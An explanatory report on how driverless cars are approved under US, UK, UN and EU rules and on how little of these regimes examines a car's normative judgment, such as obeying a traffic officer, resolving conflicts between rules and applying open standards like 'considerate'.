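# What Approval of Driverless Cars Tests, and What Judgment It Leaves Unexamined

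## How driverless cars get permission to drive, and what counts as judgment

A driverless car carries people or goods on public roads with no human driving it or watching the road for it. Before the public may ride in one, someone has to declare it fit. In most countries a government authority does this, but in the United States it is largely the manufacturer. The declaration clearly covers how well the car drives, but it is much less clear whether it also covers what the car should do when a police officer's gesture contradicts a sign, or when obeying one traffic rule means breaking another. This matters outside road transport too, because driverless cars are among the first AI systems to go through formal approval before they act among strangers. That makes them a natural precedent for certifying general AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions to carry out many kinds of tasks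 for people.

Approval applies to the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human driver watching the road. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sorts that task by timescale. Operational functions, such as steering to hold a lane, happen over milliseconds, and tactical functions, such as accepting a gap in traffic, happen over seconds. The driving task does not include choosing the destination and waypoints. Engineers also grade automation by level. Australia's National Transport Commission explains in *On-road enforcement for automated vehicles* (2023) that at Level 3 a human must take over when the system prompts them, while at Level 4 the system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop unaided, so a car with nobody at the wheel needs at least Level 4.

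No developer yet builds an ADS for every road in all weather, so each system has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. An ODD might cover the streets of one city at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, but not in snow. At the edge of the domain, or after a fault, the ADS brings the car to a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop. The approval covers only the ODD, since examiners look only at driving inside it. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, lists what a manufacturer must describe under new UN rules: geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A developer can use such a list to exclude physical conditions such as snow, but can hardly exclude social ones such as encounters with police officers.

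### Four routes to the road

Under type approval, an authority checks a vehicle type against set requirements and must approve it before any sale. The EU, Japan and South Korea use this system, and the law blog Inside Global Tech (2026) notes that countries applying the same UN regulation recognize each other's approvals. Much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer. In its file for a fully automated vehicle in the EU, the manufacturer describes the operational design domain (ODD) and how failures are handled, states that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks, and reports how it validated the system in chosen scenarios. A scenario is a defined traffic situation, such as another car cutting in, that testers run in simulation, on a track or on the road. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, then assesses the system against the regulation.

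A new UN regulation, No. 185, would put more weight on the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UN News (2026) reported the vote for it in June, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

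The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets federal safety standards and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acts afterwards. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said in the speech *Road Rules* that no federal standard covers the competence of an automated driving system, so a car that meets the existing standards may go on the road. NHTSA monitors reports of crashes and other unsafe behavior, and its power over defects extends to recalls of driving software.

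Those standards assume a human driver, though. Some braking tests, for example, measure what happens when a certain force presses a foot pedal. A car without pedals cannot comply, so it needs an exemption before commercial use, as Stacy Balk (2026) shows in the NHTSA presentation *"Driver-Out" Readiness*. Here NHTSA does decide in advance, on the manufacturer's application, but only because the car lacks required equipment. The same software in a car with ordinary controls would need no exemption.

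State operating permits add to the federal arrangement. The state requirements Balk lists include permits for testing or deployment, limits on the ODD, provisions for dealing with first responders, and reporting. In a state that issues permits, a state agency therefore decides whether and where the cars may operate, and it sees whatever documents and reports its rules require.

In Britain, the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) makes the Secretary of State responsible for authorizing driverless cars. The Secretary must judge whether a vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally" in the intended places and circumstances. The Department for Transport, in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), expects evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads. The authorization scheme had not come into force by June 2026.

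Countries combine these routes. In Britain, a car will need type approval and then authorization. Australian ministers have agreed that companies will certify their own ADS against safety criteria within the existing type-approval process, and that a new national regulator will oversee them once the cars are in use.

### Vehicle law and traffic law

One body usually sets the rules on how vehicles are built and perform, and another sets the rules on behavior in traffic. The split starts at the United Nations, where separate groups handle vehicle regulations (WP.29) and road safety (WP.1), according to *Worldwide level* on the European information site Connected Automated Driving. UNECE, the UN commission to which both groups belong, charges WP.1 with developing and harmonizing traffic rules. In the EU, the 2022 regulation on automated vehicles leaves member states free to regulate how those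 vehicles circulate and operate in traffic. Australia plans a national regulator for the companies behind the ADS, while its states and territories keep control of the road rules and the police.

This division is under strain in the United States, where NHTSA oversees vehicle safety and the states handle licensing and traffic law. The association of state transport officials wants states and localities to remain the "primary authorities" on rules of the road, the AASHTO Journal reports in *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked for a voluntary pilot program that could override what he calls a patchwork of state laws (Holland & Knight, 2026). How far federal law should displace state and local rules is still open, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

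Because of this division, an approval authority can require an ADS to obey traffic law, but it usually did not write that law and cannot settle what should happen when two of its provisions conflict. Traffic codes could leave such conflicts and gaps unresolved while human drivers handled them with common sense and police officers with discretion. An ADS handles them with whatever its developer has built into it.

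Britain comes closest to combining safety and legality, because the Secretary of State has to consider both. But the Act defines traveling "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so someone still has to decide what risk is acceptable.

### A van, a cyclist and a person in a vest

Suppose a driverless car is on a street with one lane each way and a solid center line. A stopped van blocks the car's lane, and the car can't pass without crossing the line. A cyclist is coming the other way. A person in a reflective vest stands beside the van and waves the car across. Traffic codes differ on solid lines, but in this example the code forbids crossing except at the direction of a police officer or an authorized road worker.

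- The ADS has to perceive the van and whether anyone is in it, the solid line, the cyclist's position and speed, the vest with any badge or lettering, the movement of the arm, and anyone half hidden behind the van.
- It has to predict whether the van is about to move off, when the cyclist will draw level, whether the cyclist will hold a straight course, and whether the person in the vest will step into the road.
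- Somebody or something has to decide whether this person may direct traffic, whether the wave means "cross now" or "cross after the bicycle", and whether it lifts the ban on crossing. If it does not, there is still the choice between waiting and crossing anyway, and the matter of how much risk to put on the cyclist for the passengers' convenience.

Driving skill consists of perceiving, predicting and controlling the car. It is the ability to reach a result already specified, and much of it is arithmetic. Suppose the car needs 30 meters to pull out, pass the van and return, at an average of 20 km/h, and the cyclist rides toward it at the same speed. The maneuver takes 5.4 seconds, during which the cyclist also covers 30 meters. If the car sets off when the cyclist is 60 meters away, the two meet just as the car returns to its lane. If it sets off when the cyclist is 90 meters away, they are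 still 30 meters apart at that point, or 2.7 seconds at their combined speed.

An engineer can measure all of this, but a better sensor will not determine whether 2.7 seconds is a decent margin to leave a cyclist, who gains nothing from the maneuver. That takes normative judgment, which means deciding what ought to be done when the instruction, rule or standard does not settle it. A rough way to separate normative judgment from perception and prediction is to imagine perfect information. If every position, speed and intention on the street were known, there would be no mistakes of perception or prediction, but sensible people could still disagree about whether the car should cross.

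### Three kinds of judgment

Interpreting instructions means working out who has authority and what they mean. The person in the vest may be a road-safety agent (a police officer, firefighter, road worker or other person entitled to direct traffic) or just the van's driver trying to help. Draft principles from the Department for Transport call for safe responses to instructions from emergency services and "other authorised officials", which requires some way to tell officials from everyone else. The law may also need to change. The National Transport Commission recommended changing state and territory powers so that officers can legally direct an ADS and the company responsible for it, as well as a person. Even a real officer's wave needs interpreting, since the officer may not have seen the bicycle.

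A rule conflict arises when every available action breaks some rule, or when obeying one rule defeats the purpose of another. Suppose the van has broken down and the person in the vest has no authority. Crossing the line breaks a rule, but staying put obstructs the road, perhaps with an ambulance behind. The line exists to protect oncoming traffic, so keeping to it protects nobody once the cyclist has gone by and the far lane is empty. Most human drivers would wait for the cyclist to pass, check that the lane is clear, and cross. A ranking of rules fixed in advance could permit an ADS to do the same, but somebody has to choose the ranking.

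Other rules set open standards, using words such as "reasonable" or "considerate" that state an aim without a measure. British ministers propose that self-driving vehicles take "contextually appropriate" action on hazards and be "considerate" around cyclists and others at particular risk. The UN rules compare an ADS with a competent and careful driver. A proposed text for the UN guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarize in *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats that driver as a general concept. Under this text, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and no single approach counts as better than the rest, so the company seeking approval would be the first to define how careful its system must be.

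Open standards also determine, often implicitly, who bears risk. The EU's 2022 regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparing the overall risk to occupants and other road users with that of a manually driven vehicle in similar service. Read literally, this definition could allow risk to shift from passengers to cyclists as long as the overall level stayed the same. Under the British draft, vehicles should avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is an improvement, although "disproportionate" is itself an open standard.

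### Where skill and judgment overlap

Legal definitions of the driving task do not separate skill from judgment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a later amendment by the European Commission, lists "deciding whether to overtake" among the tactical functions, alongside signaling and choosing a speed. That decision is nearly all skill on an open road with a broken line, but behind the van it includes whether to trust a stranger's word and cross a solid line.

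A car that stays behind the van may have failed to detect the vest, misclassified the wave, or followed its developer's policy of never crossing solid lines. An examiner on the pavement can't tell which, because the car is stationary in each case. Morrison counts long stops in a traffic lane among the "odd and annoying" behaviors seen in testing, so stopping is not a neutral choice.

People outside the car can also make the judgment. If an engineer sets the minimum margin to an oncoming cyclist at four seconds instead of two, the engineer has made the normative decision months before the drive, and the ADS needs only the skill to keep that margin. A remote operator may also make the decision during the trip. EU rules let a remote operator confirm a maneuver that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary. This is a form of remote assistance, in which a distant human gives advice or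 information but the ADS still does the driving. An examination of judgment therefore has to cover the developer's choices and the remote staff as well as the software.

Human driving tests do not examine judgment separately, even though new drivers may have to decide on their first day whether to obey a stranger waving at them. But a licensing authority can presume that a human candidate has spent years learning whom to obey and how to share space with others. It has no comparable reason to presume this of an ADS, and one developer's choice affects a whole fleet.

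### Four questions for every regime

The same four questions can be put to each approval regime, for each kind of judgment.

1. Is the judgment required? A rulebook may demand a response to police directions and contain nothing on what to do when those directions conflict with a sign. NHTSA is still deciding what its guidance should cover; GlobalAutoRegs (2026) list emergency responders, work zones and differing local laws among the possible chapters.

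2. Is it assessed before approval? A requirement on paper may have no test behind it. For the blocked lane, one would want to know whether anybody ever stood beside a van in a vest and waved, with and without authority, or at least reviewed the developer's policy for that case.

3. Against what pass criterion? A gap in seconds is easy to check. Sidley note that American law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which suits pedal forces far better than it suits "considerate". The UN rules take another course: in the session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduce with the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's representative explained that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and later monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. An authority then has to judge whether the manufacturer's argument is good enough.

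4. How does a failure come to light later? Most regimes have some form of in-service monitoring, a duty to collect and report safety data once vehicles are on the road. What it catches depends on what counts as reportable. A car that obeys an impostor in a vest, or waits twenty minutes behind a dead van, may hit nothing and never appear in a crash database.

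## UN Regulation No. 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426: scenario tests with numerical limits

The most exact approval tests for automated driving cover a narrow task, keeping a car in its lane on a motorway. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to automated lane keeping systems, a form of Level 3 automation that steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without driver input. The driver switches the system on, stays belted in the driver's seat and must take over when the system issues a request. If the driver does not respond, the system starts bringing the car to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

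The system may run only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. This removes most of the difficulty from the earlier example of the blocked lane, because there are no cyclists to endanger and no oncoming lane to enter. The driver can also take over if someone in a vest starts directing traffic by hand.

The original version of Regulation No. 157 took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The amended text, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during an emergency stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. In 2025 the UN forum restricted ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. By then 59 parties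 applied the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### On the track and on the road

The approval authority runs or watches a minimum set of track scenarios. The car follows a vehicle that brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or harder. It meets a stationary car, a motorcycle and a dummy pedestrian in its lane, in some runs only after the vehicle ahead swerves away. A dummy crosses the road at 5 km/h, and other vehicles cut in at various distances and speeds. The car must also drive over a harmless object, such as a manhole lid or a small branch, without braking hard.

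The manufacturer declares the limits within which the system works, and the authority chooses the speeds, positions and curves to test within them. The authority must include difficult cases and, where they exist, ones in which a crash is unavoidable, because the system is not allowed to simply switch itself off in those cases. In the road test that follows, the car must encounter every mandatory situation. It must also either drive for five hours in heavy congestion and ten in free-flowing traffic, or be tested for at least 16 hours. Simulation cannot replace the physical tests.

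### The cut-in formula

The clearest numerical limit concerns the cut-in, in which a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. The United Nations text requires the system to avoid a collision whenever

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

- TTC is the time to collision, which is the gap between the automated car's front and the other vehicle's rear, divided by the speed at which that gap is closing. The measurement applies at the moment when the other vehicle's nearest front wheel is 0.3 meters past the lane marking.
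- v is the closing speed in meters per second.
- 6 m/s² is a rate of braking. Steady braking at that rate uses up v² / (2 × 6) meters of the gap, and dividing by v turns those meters into the first term of the formula.
- 0.35 s leaves time for everything that happens before full braking.

If the automated car is traveling at 100 km/h and the other vehicle at 80 km/h, the closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. The threshold is then 0.46 + 0.35 = 0.81 seconds, or a gap of about 4.5 meters. If the other vehicle is traveling at only 40 km/h, the closing speed is 60 km/h, or 16.67 m/s, and the threshold is 1.39 + 0.35 = 1.74 seconds, or 29 meters. Anyone with the measurements can work out whether the system was required to avoid the crash.

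This applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the measuring point. Outside the specified conditions, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could, and the regulation includes models of that driver as guidance.

### The model driver

The first model driver can only brake. This driver notices a cut-in once the other vehicle has strayed more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, and needs another 0.75 seconds before the car begins to slow. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². A scenario counts as preventable if the simulated driver avoids the crash.

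Take the closing speed of 20 km/h again. During the 1.15 seconds before braking begins, the gap shrinks by 6.4 meters, and braking uses up another 3.6 meters. With 12 meters between the vehicles at the first noticeable drift, the crash is preventable. With 8 meters it is not. (These distances are not directly comparable with the 4.5 meters above, because the model starts counting while the other vehicle is still in its own lane.)

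A second driver model brakes in proportion to the predicted danger, gently at first and at up to 6 m/s² if the danger grows. The two models could give different results on whether a borderline cut-in is preventable, and an authority may take guidance from either. The drafters expected automated systems to avoid some crashes that the models of human drivers cannot.

Choosing a model driver is a normative judgment because it helps determine which crashes other people have to accept. The drafters made much of that judgment in advance, so the track test measures skill. They also decided in advance how far a lane change may inconvenience another driver, which is largely a question of manners. The system should try not to make an approaching driver brake, but if traffic leaves no alternative, it may make that driver brake at up to 3 m/s², provided the vehicles stay at least one second's travel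 apart.

### Vehicles with no driver to fall back on

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 applies the same method to fully automated vehicles. It covers passenger and goods vehicles within a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. It takes its lane-change values from Regulation No. 157 and adds values for junctions, pedestrians and cyclists, which motorway systems do not encounter.

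When the vehicle turns across oncoming traffic, drivers with priority should not have to slow down. If dense traffic justifies it, the vehicle may make them brake at up to 3 m/s², after an assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian crossing in plain view at up to 5 km/h or a cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. If something hides either of them, the vehicle must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

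The limits in the Commission's cut-in table fit the expression v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2, where v is again the closing speed and β is the vehicle's maximum braking. ρ is the 0.1 seconds needed to start emergency braking, and τ is the time braking takes to reach its maximum, 0.3 seconds for most vehicles. With β at 6 m/s² and a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds, slightly more demanding than the UN's 1.74 seconds.

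For a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers, β drops to 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in, presumably because hard braking would throw people to the floor. This raises the threshold at 60 km/h to 3.63 seconds, or about 60 meters instead of 27. When a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, β returns to 6 m/s², even if passengers are standing. The regulation therefore gives standing passengers' safety more weight against that of a motorist who cuts in than against that of a pedestrian or cyclist. This ranking is defensible, but the regulation expresses it only through the two values of β.

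A manufacturer may depart from the listed values if it documents its own assumptions, shows that they leave no unreasonable risk, and supports them with data from vehicles in service.

### The manufacturer's safety concept

Alongside the tests, the manufacturer submits a safety concept, which must be supported by a hazard analysis and describes the measures that keep the vehicle free of unreasonable risk, with or without faults. The manufacturer must show that the system does not raise risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so safer driving on open roads cannot make up for extra danger at crossings.

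The manufacturer also sets the acceptance criteria. The European Commission suggests an indicative criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running ten hours a day would need 1,000 days to drive that long, so no track test could confirm the figure. The authority instead spot-checks whether the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the validation plans are robust. It also audits the company's safety management and issues a certificate valid for at most three years.

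### What changed in 2026

The European Commission's 2026 amendment mainly concerns valet parking. The EU had previously allowed driverless vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type a year. The amendment lifts that limit only for valet parking and took effect on 24 March, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

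A parking system may not exceed 30 km/h. The time-to-collision thresholds no longer apply, so it must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" behind curves and on ramps. The manufacturer specifies this object, defined as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and so helps to set the size of the dummy its own car must stop for. Other new tests check whether the car gives way at junctions and when leaving a parking space. The approval authority sets the pass criteria.

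### Ambulances, officers and broken rules

Both regulations require the vehicle to follow the traffic rules of the country where it drives. The UN approval form includes a list of countries, on which the manufacturer declares where the system has been assessed against local rules. The requirements are much less exact for situations that call for normative judgment.

| Situation | UN Regulation No. 157 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
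|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle | Must respond. May leave its lane to form a corridor where law or common practice requires it. The road test is "recommended". No numerical criterion for the response. | Must detect it and respond appropriately. No numerical criterion. |
| Officer's signal | No separate requirement beyond traffic rules. People directing traffic are an optional test case. No numerical criterion. | Must interact safely with officers, road workers and emergency staff. Tests include signal lights "and/or" an officer's order to stop. No numerical criterion. |
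| Breaking a rule to avoid harm | May cross a lane marking in an emergency if this is at least as safe as braking and causes no other collision. No numerical criterion for that comparison. | Must brake or steer away from danger. No provision on which traffic rule may give way. |

The UN rules also list an approaching emergency vehicle as a reason for handing control back to the driver, so a human may end up making the judgment. A vehicle approved under the EU rules has no such driver. Its test with an officer covers going straight and turning left and right, but the words "and/or" seem to let an authority use traffic lights alone. An order to stop is also easier to handle than an officer waving traffic through a red light. A car could pass a test of the first by stopping for anybody in uniform, but the second would require it to put one instruction above another.

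Neither regulation settles whether a car may cross a solid line to avoid a crash. The United Nations regulation permits evasive crossing of lane markings and also requires the car to obey traffic rules, but it does not specify which takes priority. If an obstacle blocks part of the lane, the car may move partly into the next lane, provided that an ordinary lane change is impossible and the maneuver adds no risk. Once the car is more than a meter over the marking, the numerical limits for lane changes apply. The regulation also leaves open what happens if national law forbids this crossing.

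The EU rules give the highest priority to protecting human life, which suggests that a vehicle should cross a line on the road if necessary to save someone. That priority gives no guidance about the broken-down van, where nobody is in danger. The blocked-lane test requires the vehicle to avoid hitting the obstacle, so a vehicle that waited behind it for an hour would pass. The tests must also confirm that the vehicle avoids disrupting traffic, but the rules set no time limit.

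Two EU requirements are explicit moral rules. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics, and it may not put the lives of those outside the vehicle below the lives of those inside. The Commission's list of scenario parameters includes no case that tests either rule, so an authority would have to look for evidence of compliance in the design documents.

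Both regulations require manufacturers to monitor and report safety-relevant incidents after approval. Onboard recorders log collisions, emergency maneuvers and automatic safety stops, and under the EU regulation they also log requests to and from remote operators. Neither regulation's list of recorded events includes ignoring an officer or delaying an ambulance.

### What fixed tests do well, and where they stop

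One advantage of numerical scenario tests is that another laboratory can repeat them, because authorities must record the parameters. A manufacturer that fails can dispute the measurements but has little basis for disputing the calculation, and its competitors face the same formula. The result also depends less on the assessor than in the Dutch examiner-based assessment of lane keeping. Manufacturers gain little by tuning a car to one known test, because the UN requirements apply to any combination of speeds and distances within the system's limits, and the authority chooses which combination to test.

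The main objection to such tests is that they cover only situations someone has listed. The European Commission explains in the preamble to Regulation 2022/1426 that these systems are so complex that tests must be supplemented with the manufacturer's documentation. The regulation also requires manufacturers to generate further scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations. This helps, but a manufacturer that failed to imagine a situation when it built the car may well leave it out of those scenarios too. UN Regulation No. 185 goes further in the same direction by relying on safety cases.

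Adding more scenarios would not solve every problem. A tester could stage an officer waving cars through a red light as repeatably as a cut-in, with the same uniform, gesture and distance each time. But a test also needs an agreed correct result, and for a cut-in everybody agrees that the vehicles should not touch. Before testing how a car responds to a stranger in a vest directing traffic, or to a broken-down van it can pass only by crossing a solid line, somebody would have to decide what the car ought to do.

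## UN Regulation No. 185: approval by safety case

UN Regulation No. 185 gives much of that decision to the manufacturer. It sets goals, such as obeying traffic rules and not causing collisions, and the manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that its automated driving system (ADS) meets them. An authority then judges the argument. The regulation covers far more than motorway lane keeping. A manufacturer can seek approval for whatever roads and conditions it names in the system's operational design domain (ODD), in vehicles from small cars to buses and heavy trucks.

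### One set of rules under two treaties

On 24 June 2026 the UN vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted the same technical requirements as both Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 treaty, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 treaty. The session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that twelve parties voted for the global technical regulation, including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and the EU. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

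Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a regulation under the 1958 treaty binds the countries that apply it. These countries recognize one another's approvals, so a car can reach several markets after one authority has judged its safety case. This makes the first authority's reading unusually important. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competence of approval authorities also applies to an authority that receives another country's approval. The British representative replied that it applies only to the authority granting the approval.

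A global technical regulation has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into national law. Each party to the 1998 treaty is expected to start that process, and a party that cannot adopt the text gives the forum its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Countries may set stricter rules. China is preparing mandatory standards based on the text, with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, as reported in Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The United States voted in favor, but Sidley thinks the country "almost certainly" won't turn the text into federal regulations.

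Based on the United Nations' formal notification, Regulation No. 185 should take effect on or about 30 January 2027. The six-month objection period runs from 30 July 2026, and the regulation enters into force on the day it counts as adopted. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gave January 2027 for the new rules, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month". Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has been in the 1998 treaty's registry since the day of the vote.

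### What the manufacturer submits

The manufacturer must run a safety management system, which is a set of responsibilities, procedures and records for controlling hazards from development through the vehicles' use on the road. Sidley describes periodic independent audits, both internal and external. An auditor can check whether the company has a procedure for deciding how its cars respond to a police officer's wave, but can't tell from the procedure alone whether the company decided well.

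The manufacturer validates the ADS in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and also has to show that these test environments are credible. The simulator needs particular attention because it can produce any number of reassuring results. A simulated wet road, for instance, should lengthen stopping distances about as much as a real one does. The January 2026 draft even called for information about the qualifications of individuals working with the simulation tools. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that this was too prescriptive.

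In the safety case, the manufacturer uses all this material to describe the system and its safety concept, and to argue, through claims supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. For the person in a reflective vest beside the stopped van, a manufacturer might claim that its ADS follows directions from road-safety agents and ignores everyone else's. It would then have to show that the ADS can detect a person directing traffic, distinguish a road worker from a bystander, interpret the gesture correctly and choose a safe maneuver. Simulation might support the first step and track tests the third. But without evidence about bystanders in vests, the second step would be unsupported, and so would the overall claim, however good the sensors are.

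An independent reviewer must also examine the safety case. The carmakers noted that the draft did not specify what qualifications the reviewer needs or whether the reviewer may work for the manufacturer.

The approval authority then audits the management system, assesses the test environments and reviews the safety case. In countries that adopt the global technical regulation without type approval, a designated assessor may do this instead. Under the draft, confirmatory tests follow "at the option of the Contracting Party", so a country adopting that text could rely on documents and audits without running a test of its own. The carmakers complained that the draft did not define the scenarios precisely.

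### Why the drafters chose an argument over a pass mark

The drafters wanted performance-based, technology-neutral rules that set out what an ADS must achieve but not how. The same requirement can then apply to a car with laser sensors and one with only cameras. The rules also had to suit countries with different approval systems. Australia, for example, belongs to the 1958 treaty but issues no type approvals, and its representative welcomed the draft's recognition of this. At the June session, the carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA praised the safety case for keeping safety high while leaving room for innovation.

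Good numerical standards for general driving may not exist yet either. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out that NHTSA acknowledged in a 2025 proposal that the "data, methods, and metrics" for performance standards were still missing. A braking formula is much easier to write for a motorway than for a residential street with parked vans, children and cyclists. Without a good formula, the choice is between a rough number and a reasoned argument, and an argument can at least cover situations peculiar to one city or one design.

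The carmakers supported adoption but objected that the draft was vague. Manufacturers must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations, and the draft did not specify how many scenarios would be enough, so the carmakers feared they would have to test endlessly. They also argued that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft requires. The carmakers have an interest in lighter review, but this second objection is serious, since an assessor without that capacity may accept a long, well-organized document that omits an important hazard.

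American licensing officials worried about the same weakness. In comments on the draft, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators asked for independent third-party review and public summaries of safety cases (AAMVA, 2026). Publication would especially help with examining judgment, because a firefighter or cycling group might notice that a manufacturer had misunderstood a hand signal or chosen too small a margin, but only if they could read the relevant part of the case.

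### Which judgments the rules require

The behavioral requirements are short. The wording quoted here is from the January draft of the global technical regulation. The last amendments to Regulation No. 185 before the vote mostly tidied its numbering and brackets, but they also changed requirements on fallback and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

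**Collisions.** The driving behavior of the ADS "shall not cause" a collision. A car hit from behind while waiting at a red light presumably didn't cause the collision. But suppose the ADS pulls out around the van, and an oncoming cyclist swerves and falls without touching the car. Whether the ADS caused the fall depends partly on how much room the cyclist was entitled to expect, which is a normative judgment. Regulation No. 157 settles that judgment in advance for one maneuver, the cut-in, with a formula. Under Regulation No. 185, the manufacturer has to make the judgment and defend it.

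The carmakers said the ban on causing collisions was unachievable because of hidden objects, unpredictable road users and the physical limits of braking. They wanted a test of unreasonable risk instead, which would be more realistic but would give the manufacturer another loosely defined standard to interpret. When a crash is unavoidable, the ADS must "aim to mitigate its severity", but this phrase doesn't specify how to weigh harm to a passenger against harm to a pedestrian.

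The drafters also discussed whose safety the regulation should consider. An expert from the organization Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. Other experts noted that the draft already lists animal behaviors in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to explore the proposal further in July, after the vote.

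**Traffic rules.** The ADS must comply with traffic rules "in accordance with the application of relevant law" where it operates. Those words seem to leave exceptions to local law. If that law excuses a driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a child, the ADS can presumably cross too. If the law has no such exception, the quoted requirements on traffic rules and collisions do not establish which takes priority. They help even less with the broken-down van, where crossing the line would ease an obstruction but not prevent a crash.

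The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that federal regulators could not treat traffic laws as an objective standard, because the laws differ from place to place and often call for judgment and discretion. This is a fair objection to copying the clause into American vehicle standards. It also means that the clause partly requires judgment, though it appears to require only compliance with traffic law.

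The ADS must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. A British proposal for the guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), explains that other drivers may still have to adapt their speed when an automated vehicle joins from a ramp, slows for a light or waits to turn across traffic. Without this clarification, a manufacturer might have made cars that yielded so readily they never entered a busy road. But these ordinary examples give little help in deciding how long a car may wait behind a broken-down van before its caution becomes unreasonable.

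The ADS must have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from road-safety agents (police officers and others entitled to direct traffic). After a collision, the vehicle must stay where it is unless an agent directs it to move. The ADS must therefore both recognise an agent and respond in a way that suits the instruction.

### How a car may answer an officer

The draft guidance allows several responses, some of which pass the judgment to a human. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, a manufacturer may use remote intervention or let the officer drive the vehicle. If a user is ready to take over, the ADS may hand control to that person. GlobalAutoRegs also summarizes a later proposal that adds another appropriate response, switching off the ADS so that someone or something else can comply.

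These options are sensible, since an officer who needs a car moved from a fire scene may care little whether software or a human moves it. But each option changes what the authority needs to examine. With a remote operator, it would want to know how quickly the operator sees the officer, whether the camera shows the whole scene, and what happens if twenty cars need help at once. Letting the officer drive requires usable controls and an officer who knows how to reach them. Having a passenger take over would depend on someone being awake in the driver's seat, and a robotaxi's only passenger may be asleep in the back.

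A separate UK paper distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, in which a distant human performs the driving task. It also suggests possible new requirements for how an ADS should behave when expected remote support does not arrive, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). One such case would be a car with no mobile signal and an officer standing in front of it.

The guidance's examples of instructions include pulling over, giving way, moving out of the way, avoiding a particular road and not overtaking. A vehicle can obey most of these without breaking another rule, but moving out of the way is harder if the only free space lies beyond a solid line or a red light. The listed ways of giving an instruction include lights, sirens, audio messages and written signs, but the summary does not mention hand signals, which the person beside the van is using.

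All this guidance is still in draft, and WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 should take effect. Adoption would not make the suggested strategies mandatory. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, the drafters specified that the guidance adds no requirements and that the regulations remain the only authoritative texts.

### What the authority checks before approval

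Sections 6 and 7 of Regulation No. 185 contain the requirements for the ADS and the manufacturer, and section 8 contains the provisions for assessing them. On 30 September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper pointing out that some requirements have no specific assessment provision and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the paper, the United Kingdom asks whether the drafters should keep section 8 as it is, align it, simplify it, merge it into other sections or remove it.

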